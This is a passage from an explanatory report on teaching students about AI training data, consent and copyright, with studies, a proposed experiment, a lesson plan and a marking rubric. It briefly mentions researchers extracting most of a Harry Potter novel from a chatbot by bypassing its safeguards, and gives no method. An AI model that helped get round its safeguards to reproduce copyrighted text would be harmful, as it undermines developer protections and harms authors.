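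Afterwards, 36.6 per cent said they would pay more for human writing. Of these, 64 per cent said they cared about writers' livelihoods and about a third had ethical or environmental concerns. Among those who said they would pay more, the AI label had a larger effect on ratings (half a standard deviation) but still made no real difference to what they offered. Abel and Johnson conclude that stated bias against AI may be a poor guide to what people will pay.

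However, the experiment was a weak test of whether moral concerns change behaviour. The money went back to the researchers, so participants who cared about novelists couldn't help one by offering less. They were already halfway through the story and wanted to know what happened. They chose privately, so they couldn't use the choice to show others their values. The label identified who wrote the story but didn't explain how ChatGPT had learned to imitate a living author. A reader in a shop choosing between a book by a person and one by an AI might behave differently.

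Some people do avoid the tools on principle. O'Brien, Parker and colleagues (2025), in *A survey of generative AI adoption and perceived productivity among scientists*, surveyed 868 scientists who write code for their research, nearly all of them in the United States. Of those who had never tried AI coding tools or had given up on them, 210 explained why. Forty-five gave ethical reasons. The same number wanted to keep or develop their own skills, 42 had no need of the tools, 41 found they saved no time and 40 found them inaccurate.

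Ethics was therefore as common a reason as any, but training data was only part of it. Twenty-five people mentioned the environment, and 24 objected to AI companies and their practices. The objections to companies included the view that training "is basically theft". So at most about two dozen of the 868 scientists, under 3 per cent, gave a reason for refusing that could include training.

One scientist wrote that the environmental and social harm wasn't worth the small amount of time the tools would save. That is sensible reasoning, but the objection might no longer hold if the tools saved more time. O'Brien and colleagues collected their answers in July and August 2025, and AI has become far better at writing code since then, so scientists who refuse to use it now give up more. The survey also provides little evidence about scientists who share the objection but use the tools anyway, because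 only those who had avoided or abandoned the tools had to give their reasons.

### Informing people or steering them

A fact informs people if it changes their judgement by giving them a reason they recognise as relevant. A text that changes their judgement in some other way, such as through its tone, its omissions, or hints about the answer the author wants, steers them. A text can steer people even if every sentence is true. The course that covered Meta's pirated books but never mentioned Olmo 3 did this, and a developer's web page would do so if it explained how models learn patterns but omitted the books.

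Bara's four sentences are fairly neutral in tone, but the experiment can't show whether participants were responding to the information in them. The comparison group read nothing, so perhaps any paragraph about AI would have made people warier. Participants who read an explanation before answering moral questions may also guess that the researchers expect disapproval, and answer accordingly.

Giving people no information isn't neutral either. If Tully and colleagues are right, people who know little about AI approve of it partly because it seems magical to them, and their approval is no more considered than the disapproval of someone who has just read a protest leaflet.

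A better study would compare two image generators, one that a developer trained on pictures copied without permission and one trained on pictures whose owners had allowed it. Both kinds exist, so the researchers would not need to deceive anybody. The study could run like this:

1. Recruit 1,600 people and assign each of them at random to judge one of the two generators.
2. Give half the people in each group a short, accurate account of how its developer trained it and where the pictures came from. Give the rest a text of the same length about something else, such as the sizes of picture it can make.
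3. Check that readers understood the text, then ask how acceptable it is to use the generator, to sell the pictures and to imitate a living artist with it. Ask for their reasons in their own words.
4. Show everyone who read about training two further texts, one by an artists' organisation and one by a developer, in random order. A fact-checker approves both. Then ask the same questions again.
5. A month later, offer everybody a picture of their choice. They can have it free from the generator trained without permission, or give up a dollar of their payment to have it made by the other one.

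The answers at step 3 would show whether people respond to what the account says:

| Effect of reading about training | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| Acceptability falls only for the generator trained without permission | People are using the fact about permission |
| Acceptability falls about equally for both | People dislike something that the generators share, or the mere mention of training puts them off |
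| Acceptability falls for neither | People already knew, or don't think that it matters |

An equal fall for both generators would not prove that the text had steered people. Someone who worries about illustrators' incomes has good reason to object to both, since permission doesn't reduce the competition. People's written reasons would help distinguish this concern from vague unease.

Step 4 tests how firmly the judgements rest on reasons. If people reach roughly the same judgement whichever text they read first, they are probably responding to the arguments. If those who read the artists' text last remain much more critical than those who read the developer's text last, the reading order is influencing them, and a teacher who always finishes with the same side could influence a class in the same way.

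The number of participants follows from the size of the effect that the researchers want to detect. With the usual standards (a 5 per cent risk of a false alarm and an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real effect), the smallest difference between two groups of *n* people that a study can reliably detect is about:

2.8 × √(2 ÷ *n*) standard deviations

For groups of 50, like those in Bara's first experiment, this comes to 0.56. The new study has a harder task because it tests whether the text has a bigger effect on one generator than on the other. That comparison involves four groups, so the 2 in the formula becomes a 4. With 400 people in each group, the study could detect a difference of 0.28, the same size as the effect of Abel and Johnson's AI label on ratings.

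Paying a dollar at step 5 is a small sacrifice, and some people will make it to look good to the researchers. But unlike offering less for the ending of a story, it does something about the complaint, because it supports a generator whose developer asked permission. The month's delay matters as much as the money, because people who disapprove just after reading a text but have forgotten it four weeks later would count as successes in most experiments so far.

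## Raising these questions in learning resources

Teachers already have an official text to start from. The AILit Framework, in which the EU and the OECD set out what pupils should learn about AI, includes a competence on copying and authorship. Its label is Create with AI 4, and it concerns how AI "can safeguard or violate content authenticity and intellectual property". It has three levels:

| Level | What learners should be able to do | Classroom activity |
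|---|---|---|
| Basic | Know that generated content may copy protected work, and see what this means for the people who made it | Discuss generated music that imitates a famous artist, and the questions it raises about copyright, ownership and credit |
| Intermediate | Decide when a creative task calls for attribution, for permission or for avoiding AI, and act on this in their own work | Compare original work with generated poems, discuss what makes something original, and find the school's rules on crediting AI |
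| Advanced | Assess the ethics of AI outputs in creative work, tell inspiration from replication, and justify their own use | Compare art by a person, by an AI system and by an artist using AI, then discuss who deserves credit and what copyright should protect |

The order makes sense because learners first notice that a song may copy somebody, then consider their own conduct, and finally take on hard cases like the wall hanging made from generated portraits.

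All three activities, however, start from a finished output and deal with who made it. They do not cover the data that went into the tool or the terms on which developers collected it. The word "permission" appears only at the intermediate level, where it concerns the pupil's own task, not the developer's collection of data. A class could complete all three levels without learning that some developers copied books without permission.

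The framework does include a knowledge statement that datasets may contain material obtained without consent, which the website lists under Create with AI 4. Under the same competence, the PDF edition from the OECD and European Union instead cites a statement about types of AI system, and the skills and attitudes match those of Create with AI 2. This is probably a copy-and-paste error. As a result, this competence doesn't direct teachers who use the PDF to the statement about consent.

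The gap may also have a structural cause. The OECD and European Union spread ethics across all the competences instead of making it a separate topic. This keeps ethical questions close to real tasks, but it also makes it easy for lesson writers to assume that another lesson covers consent. The AILit Framework's *AI for Science Communication*, an official example lesson for 12- to 16-year-olds, has pupils use generative tools to explain science to other people. The lesson would be a natural place to discuss credit, but it covers three other competences and not Create with AI 4.

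A teacher can fill the gap by adding a question to each activity:

- For the imitation song, did the musician agree to the developer's use of the recordings, and would it matter if they had?
- For the poems, what has the developer published about where the model's training text came from?
- For the three artworks, would your answers change if the developer had trained the generator only on pictures whose owners agreed?

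### What students learn by training a small model

Questions about training data make little sense to someone who thinks a chatbot searches the web. Pope and Tedre (2026), in *Turning Language Model Training from Black Box into a Sandbox*, tested a way to correct that idea. Their Little Language Machine is a web page where students choose or upload text and train a language model on their own laptops. These models have a few million parameters, while commercial ones have billions. Their output starts as random characters and becomes readable text within minutes.

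Students on a compulsory first-year computing course at a Finnish university used it for homework. Before and after, they explained in their own words why language models sometimes produce wrong or nonsensical text. Among the 162 who completed everything and agreed to take part, the share who attributed these errors to the training data rose from 13 to 38 per cent. Mentions of misconceptions, such as the idea that the model searches the web badly or mistranslates from English, fell from 37 to 10.

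The exercise took a week and had no control group. The course had not yet covered language models, so other lessons probably don't explain the change. But the homework told students to watch how data and training affected the output, and some may simply have repeated this when they answered the question again. After the exercise, about six in ten still did not mention training data.

Some of the new answers may also be only partly right. Students often wrote that the training data was too small or the training too short. That is true of a tiny model trained on a few stories, but commercial models trained on trillions of tokens also produce made-up references. Pope and Tedre's study shows that training a model can change how students explain errors, but it did not measure ethical thinking, so it cannot show whether training a model also changes how students judge the use of other people's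 work.

The same idea works without computers. Swift (2026), in *LLMs Unplugged*, describes a workshop where people read a page of a children's book and tally in a grid which words follow which. They then roll dice to choose each next word in proportion to the tallies. About 400 people have taken part at the Australian National University, most of them senior public servants. Participants say the workshop gives them a new picture of how chatbots work, but Swift has not yet tested what they learn.

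Participants most often conclude that language models are "just" probability and do not reason. A grid of word pairs can't support that conclusion, because it shows nothing about what a model with billions of parameters can do. The workshop would be a better starting point for discussing copying. Two of the books Swift mentions, *Dear Zoo* and *The Cat in the Hat*, are still in copyright. Few people would say that a class needs permission to count the words in a picture book. Students can then discuss what changes, if anything, when a company does something similar with millions of books and sells the result.

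Teenagers who choose the training text themselves face these questions directly. *Building babyGPTs* (Morales-Navarro, Noh and Kafai, 2025) describes three ninth-graders who built a generator of Marvel film scripts during a five-day school workshop. A researcher asked them about training on data without its creators' permission. One replied that the scripts were copyrighted, so the team couldn't use them, though the team still trained its model on them. Another thought that the people who created the characters should get some credit. The third said "Sure, why not?" but later agreed about credit. He then imagined selling Marvel a script that a model had produced from Marvel's own scripts.

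According to Penn GSE, the University of Pennsylvania's education school, students in these workshops also asked whether they should take credit for something AI had written.

In a later workshop, sixteen teenagers at a science centre built generators of recipes, song lyrics and film scripts. Morales-Navarro, Noh and colleagues (2026) report in *Building to Understand* that the teenagers' worries about copyright were mostly about getting into legal trouble. One boy asked another what would happen if he got sued over other people's lyrics. A few minutes later, he said that his own team's recipes came from the internet, so anyone could use them. Another boy said "we need permission", which he had learned in a youth court programme.

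Most of the ethical discussion took place during activities the researchers had designed to prompt it. One day, each team drew up an ethical matrix, a table that sets the people affected against values to show conflicts between them. The next day, teams chose three of eight cards with questions about subjects such as data collection, transparency and harm, and answered them for their own project. They presented their answers on a poster and took questions from other teams.

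The teenagers were volunteers with an interest in science, and the researchers did not measure how common each idea was. Still, the workshop suggests that building a model does not by itself make people think about whose work they are using, so teachers have to set aside time for the question. It also helps to have students defend their data to one another, since the teenagers found faults in other teams' projects more easily than in their own. Even after building a model, some participants still said that models search their training data.

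### Searching, reading and crediting

Students could also search a training collection for an author they know, although nobody seems to have tested this in a classroom. *The Atlantic*'s search tool for the pirate collection Library Genesis would be suitable. The teacher would need to explain that finding a local novelist's book shows that the collection contained it, but not that a particular chatbot's developer used it. If the book doesn't appear, the developer may still have got it somewhere else.

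Students probably won't be able to settle the question, and they should know that the novelist often can't either. *Governing Copyright Responsibly in the Era of Generative AI* (2026) cites a British government survey in which 22 per cent of artists said that developers had trained on their work and 63 per cent were unsure. It also points out that British law does not require developers to publish what they used.

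Duke University's *Is AI Theft?*, a page from a toolkit for university teachers, suggests asking ChatGPT for the full text of a copyrighted work, such as a textbook chapter. If it refuses, students may wrongly infer that the model doesn't contain the chapter. A refusal shows only that the safeguards worked, and Ahmed and colleagues got most of a Harry Potter novel out of a chatbot by bypassing its safeguards.

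Reading a developer's own documentation takes less preparation. One of the framework's basic activities uses model cards, which are short documents describing a system's training data, purpose and limits, but the class discusses only what the system is suitable for. A teacher could instead hand out the training summaries that EU law requires, such as OpenAI's for GPT-6 Astra and the one for the Swiss model Apertus, which earned far better marks for transparency. For each model, students try to find out whose work was used in training, on what terms, and whether a particular newspaper could tell if its work was included. They write "can't tell" where the document doesn't contain the answer.

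The Knowing Machines research project offers further questions in a field guide for people who work with datasets. The effect of such aids is less clear. Boyd (2020), in *Understanding and Intervening in Machine Learning Ethics*, noted that nobody yet knew whether they would help engineers find and deal with ethical problems.

Students can also practise writing credit statements. Bañuelos's *AI-ATLI* provides an online form that generates a statement of AI use from a few choices and the details of a tool. It also has icons showing whether other people may upload the work to an AI system. A form like this probably helps, as the menu of authors seemed to in the postcard study.

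For older students, a good example is the statement on AI use in *Specialization, Diversity, and Scaling in Child-Scale Language Models* (2026). The researchers list their uses of AI, including planning, analysis, literature search and rephrasing. They say they checked its code, citations and claims against primary sources, and they accept responsibility for the result. They don't name the tool, so a reader can't look up how its developer obtained the training data.

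A separate note in the same paper describes its two datasets. One consists of recordings of children, which other researchers collected under approved consent procedures. The other is entirely synthetic, or computer-generated. Students could discuss whether using synthetic data resolves the ethical questions. The synthetic dialogues don't put any child's privacy at risk, but the program that generated them had training data too.

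### A 90-minute lesson

A lesson for about thirty 15-year-olds could combine several of these activities. It needs paper and a way to draw random numbers, but no chatbot. Nobody has tried this combination, so the timings are estimates.

1. **Minutes 0–8.** The teacher describes a chatbot whose developer trained it on novels without asking the authors. Each student writes down privately whether it would be all right to use this chatbot to check the German in a story, and why.
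2. **Minutes 8–28.** Each student finishes the sentence "The sea was…" with one word. On the same slip, they say whether a class model may use the sentence, may use it only with their name, or may not use it. The teacher tallies the permitted words on the board, and students generate sentences by drawing random numbers. Then one writer withdraws, and the class counts again.
3. **Minutes 28–43.** Pairs sort eight printed facts under four headings: what went in, on what terms, what came out, and who made the output.
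4. **Minutes 43–60.** Pairs read about two novelists, one who objects to training and one who welcomes it. They write down the best reason for each view and a fact that might change each novelist's mind.
5. **Minutes 60–75.** Students go to the corner of the room that matches their view: use the chatbot, use a different tool, use neither, or not sure. They explain their choice and may move. The teacher then changes the facts of the case, one at a time.
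6. **Minutes 75–90.** Students answer the original question again in a paragraph. They include the strongest objection to their answer and something that would change their mind.

In the second step, suppose that 22 students let the model use their sentences. Nine of them wrote "calm" and one wrote "hungry". The model produces "calm" 41 per cent of the time (9 ÷ 22). If one of those nine students withdraws, the figure falls to 38 per cent (8 ÷ 21), a change nobody would notice. If the student who wrote "hungry" withdraws, the model can no longer produce that word. Students see that one person's influence depends on how many others wrote the same thing. They also see that asking permission left the model with eight fewer sentences. The teacher should add that a commercial model has no such tally, so it does not change when a novelist withdraws after training.

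The facts for the third step should include some that are awkward for each side. For example, one card could give Judge Alsup's ruling against Anthropic over its pirated library, and another his ruling that training on books was fair use. Another pair of cards could contrast Olmo 3's open training data with most leading companies' secrecy about theirs. Each fact needs a date, because the law is changing.

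Two novelists interviewed by Gero and colleagues would suit the fourth step. One was delighted to have influenced a language model, and the other found their work in Books3. No developer had asked either of them, and they differ only in how they feel about it. The class can discuss whether the developer also wronged the delighted novelist. Students who say yes think the wrong lies in not asking, and those who say no think it lies in acting against somebody's wishes.

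The two accounts should be similar in length and equally vivid. Half the pairs should read the objector's account first, and the rest should read the other novelist's first, in case the order influences them.

A 2024 case study from the University of San Francisco presents questions from artists in several roles. The photographer asks whether image generators do anything that people in creative jobs don't, since both learn from existing work. Giving this argument to an artist is useful because students then can't guess people's opinions from their jobs. But all the questions come from artists, and none of them needs the tool for anything other than art.

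The fifth step can fill that gap with an activity borrowed from the AILit Framework, in which pupils move between corners to show whether a person or AI should do a task. The teacher might say that the developer has now asked every author for permission, then that the user is a nurse who needs a translation, and then that the student wants a chapter in a living novelist's style. A pupil who moves only after the first change probably cares most about consent, while one who moves only after the last is probably more worried about competition.

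Before students begin, the teacher should tell them how common each novelist's view is, for example by sharing figures from the survey of British writers, who overwhelmingly wanted developers to ask permission. Otherwise, presenting one novelist on each side would suggest that creators are evenly divided on whether developers should ask.

### Marking the reasoning

A teacher can mark the final paragraph without marking the verdict. The course in *Practising responsibility* (2025), on ethics in language technology, is a partial model. Its students prepare a presentation for high-school pupils and get marks for accuracy, clarity, relevance, good examples and interaction with the audience. The position they take doesn't affect the mark, but neither does their handling of opposing arguments, which matters more in this lesson. A scheme with eight marks could look like this:

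| | 2 marks | 1 mark | 0 marks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facts | Correct, and clear about what nobody outside the company knows | A small mistake that doesn't affect the argument | The argument depends on something false |
| Reasons | Explains why the facts support the verdict | States facts and a verdict without connecting them | Only a verdict |
| Objection | A strong one, in words its supporters would accept | A weak or distorted one | None |
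| Changing your mind | Names a fact that would change the verdict, or explains why none would | Says only that more information would help | Nothing |

The last row has to allow for students whose view doesn't depend on facts about training. Someone who believes people should write their own stories without any machine may have thought about it as carefully as anyone else.

Two students could then reach opposite verdicts and both get full marks:

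- One would use the chatbot for the German, because the company was wrong to keep pirated books but checking verbs takes no readers from the authors. She admits that she still benefits from the copying, and would switch if a tool whose developer had asked permission were good enough.
- The other would not use it, because nobody asked the novelists and at least one of them minded. He admits that his refusal won't undo the training, and would change his mind if authors could say no and the company obeyed.

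A third student writes that AI companies are thieves and that chatbots paste together pieces of stolen books. He would get one mark at most, even from a teacher who agrees with him about the companies.

Teachers shouldn't give students marks for changing their minds during the lesson, because that would reward students who pretend to. They also shouldn't mark what students do at home. Boyd describes ethical sensitivity as a tendency to notice, analyse and act on the ethical side of one's work. Students can show in a paragraph that they notice and analyse ethical questions, but a school can't fairly grade whether a teenager uses a chatbot at the weekend.

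Teachers can check their marking by asking a colleague to mark some paragraphs with the verdict covered up. They can also compare the average marks of students who would use the chatbot with those of students who wouldn't. A small gap in one class could easily be chance, but a gap in the same direction every year suggests that the marking scheme favours one side or that the lesson explains one side's arguments better.

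Hossain and colleagues propose a rubric for teacher training with three levels, Emerging, Competent and Advanced. It covers ethical reasoning, among other things, but they have not tested it.

### Moralising and false balance

Duke's page shows how a resource can push students towards a conclusion even when its facts are fair. It explains the companies' fair-use defence, but it opens with the wildlife photographer Tim Flach comparing the collection of artists' work to a parasite. The first discussion question is whether students have heard creators speak out and, if so, "are you sympathetic?", so students who disagree with the creators have to present themselves as unsympathetic. Another prompt, "How does AI harm journalism?", presupposes that it does.

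Teachers could keep Flach's words but ask different questions about them. The Prindle Institute distinguishes between the claim that training infringes copyright, the complaint that developers are free riders who use artists' images without paying and so threaten their livelihoods, and the question of whether AI can contribute to art. Students could take Flach's anger seriously without having to share it by working out which of these complaints he is making and whether payment would answer it.

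Cybernetic Forests' *Critical Topics*, an open course on AI images, raises good questions about whether people can anticipate every use of the pictures they post. It also says that artists never expected their uploads to train AI. That was true for years but is less true now, so the course needs to date the claim.

Smaller details can be moralising too. Bañuelos notes on the credit-statement page that GPT-4o evaporates as much fresh water as almost 1.2 million people drink in a year. Energy and water use are proper subjects for a lesson, but a student reading this page only wants to credit a tool.

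A resource can also steer students towards approving of generative tools. Stanford CRAFT, a collection of AI lessons for high schools, includes one that uses Adobe's Firefly to show how image generators work. Firefly's training data was sourced more carefully than that of some other generators, so students who see only Firefly might assume that developers normally ask permission to use training data.

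A teacher who worries about preaching may overcorrect and treat everything as a matter of opinion. One of the teenagers at the science centre argued that film scripts could not be in copyright because anyone could read them online. This is a mistake about the law, and a teacher who calls it an interesting perspective leaves the student misinformed. Similarly, a court examined the evidence and found that Anthropic downloaded pirated books, so whether it did so is not a matter for debate.

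Presenting a question as a debate between two equal sides can also leave out better answers. In a Stanford CRAFT lesson on music, students debate whether general access to music-making matters more than protecting artists. A generator trained on licensed recordings might provide some of both, but students could easily miss that option because of how the question is worded.

The wording of these questions matters even when nobody is taking sides. In *What are the ethical implications of AI-generated artwork?*, another 90-minute lesson from the same collection, Kassymov and Braly ask whether it is ethical "for AI to use artists' work without permission or attribution". People at a company decided to use the work, not the AI, and a question about them would be easier to answer. Permission and attribution also need separate questions, because some creators want to be asked but don't want to be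 named.

In general, a resource should state established facts plainly, report what each court decided and when, and leave open whether it is right to use the tools. It can still answer some other moral questions. For example, handing in a generated essay as one's own work is dishonest, and a teacher can tell students that.

### A note on the resource's own sources

A textbook or website that teaches students to credit their sources should also document its own. Some publishers have begun to do this. The copyright page of *Experimenting With AI* (Chana, 2026), a book of classroom activities, forbids using the book to train AI and discloses that generative AI created the "curricular integration examples throughout the book".

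The publisher is therefore claiming a choice that many authors never had when developers trained the tools it used. This is no more hypocritical than the objecting novelist checking her German with a chatbot, and the case would make a good class exercise. As a record, however, the note is of little use because it doesn't name the tool, identify the individual examples or say who checked them. The machine-translation notice on the AILit Framework's science lesson is more helpful in one respect, because it tells readers to consult the English version if anything is unclear.

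For an invented online guide called *Whose Words?*, a fuller note might read:

> Maeve Tolland and Idris Kaya, who teach English and computing, wrote this guide and are responsible for its content. We checked the legal information against court rulings on 20 November 2026. Several cases are still open, so please look for newer rulings. The two novelists in chapter 3 come from a published interview study, and we did not speak to them. The illustrator in chapter 4 let us use her drawing and asked us not to name her. We used Olmo 3 to draft the twelve quiz questions marked "AI draft", then rewrote seven and checked all the answers. We chose Olmo 3 because its developers publish their training data, but we can't tell whose writing shaped the questions. A teachers' charity paid for our time. We took nothing from AI companies or from organisations that license creators' work. You may copy and adapt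 our text if you credit us, but not the drawing. You may put the text into a chatbot to translate or simplify it, but please ask us before you train a model on it.

The label "AI draft" beside each question matters more than the paragraph about AI, because few students doing a quiz will look up the credits. The line about money lets readers take the authors' interests into account, as they would with a survey from Adobe or the Authors Guild.

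Writers of such notes should also be careful about what they license. Smartcopying's *Using Generative AI Platforms in Schools* tells Australian schools that copyright in generated material depends on the kind of tool, the prompts and the form of the final output. If Tolland and Kaya had used a picture made only by prompting, they should have labelled it and claimed no rights over it.

The request about training is written for people, and a crawler is unlikely to act on a sentence in English, so the authors would need to repeat it in the site's robots.txt file. They would also have to revise the note whenever they changed the guide. If they replaced the quiz with one from another chatbot and left the old note in place, it would mislead readers about the subject the guide teaches.
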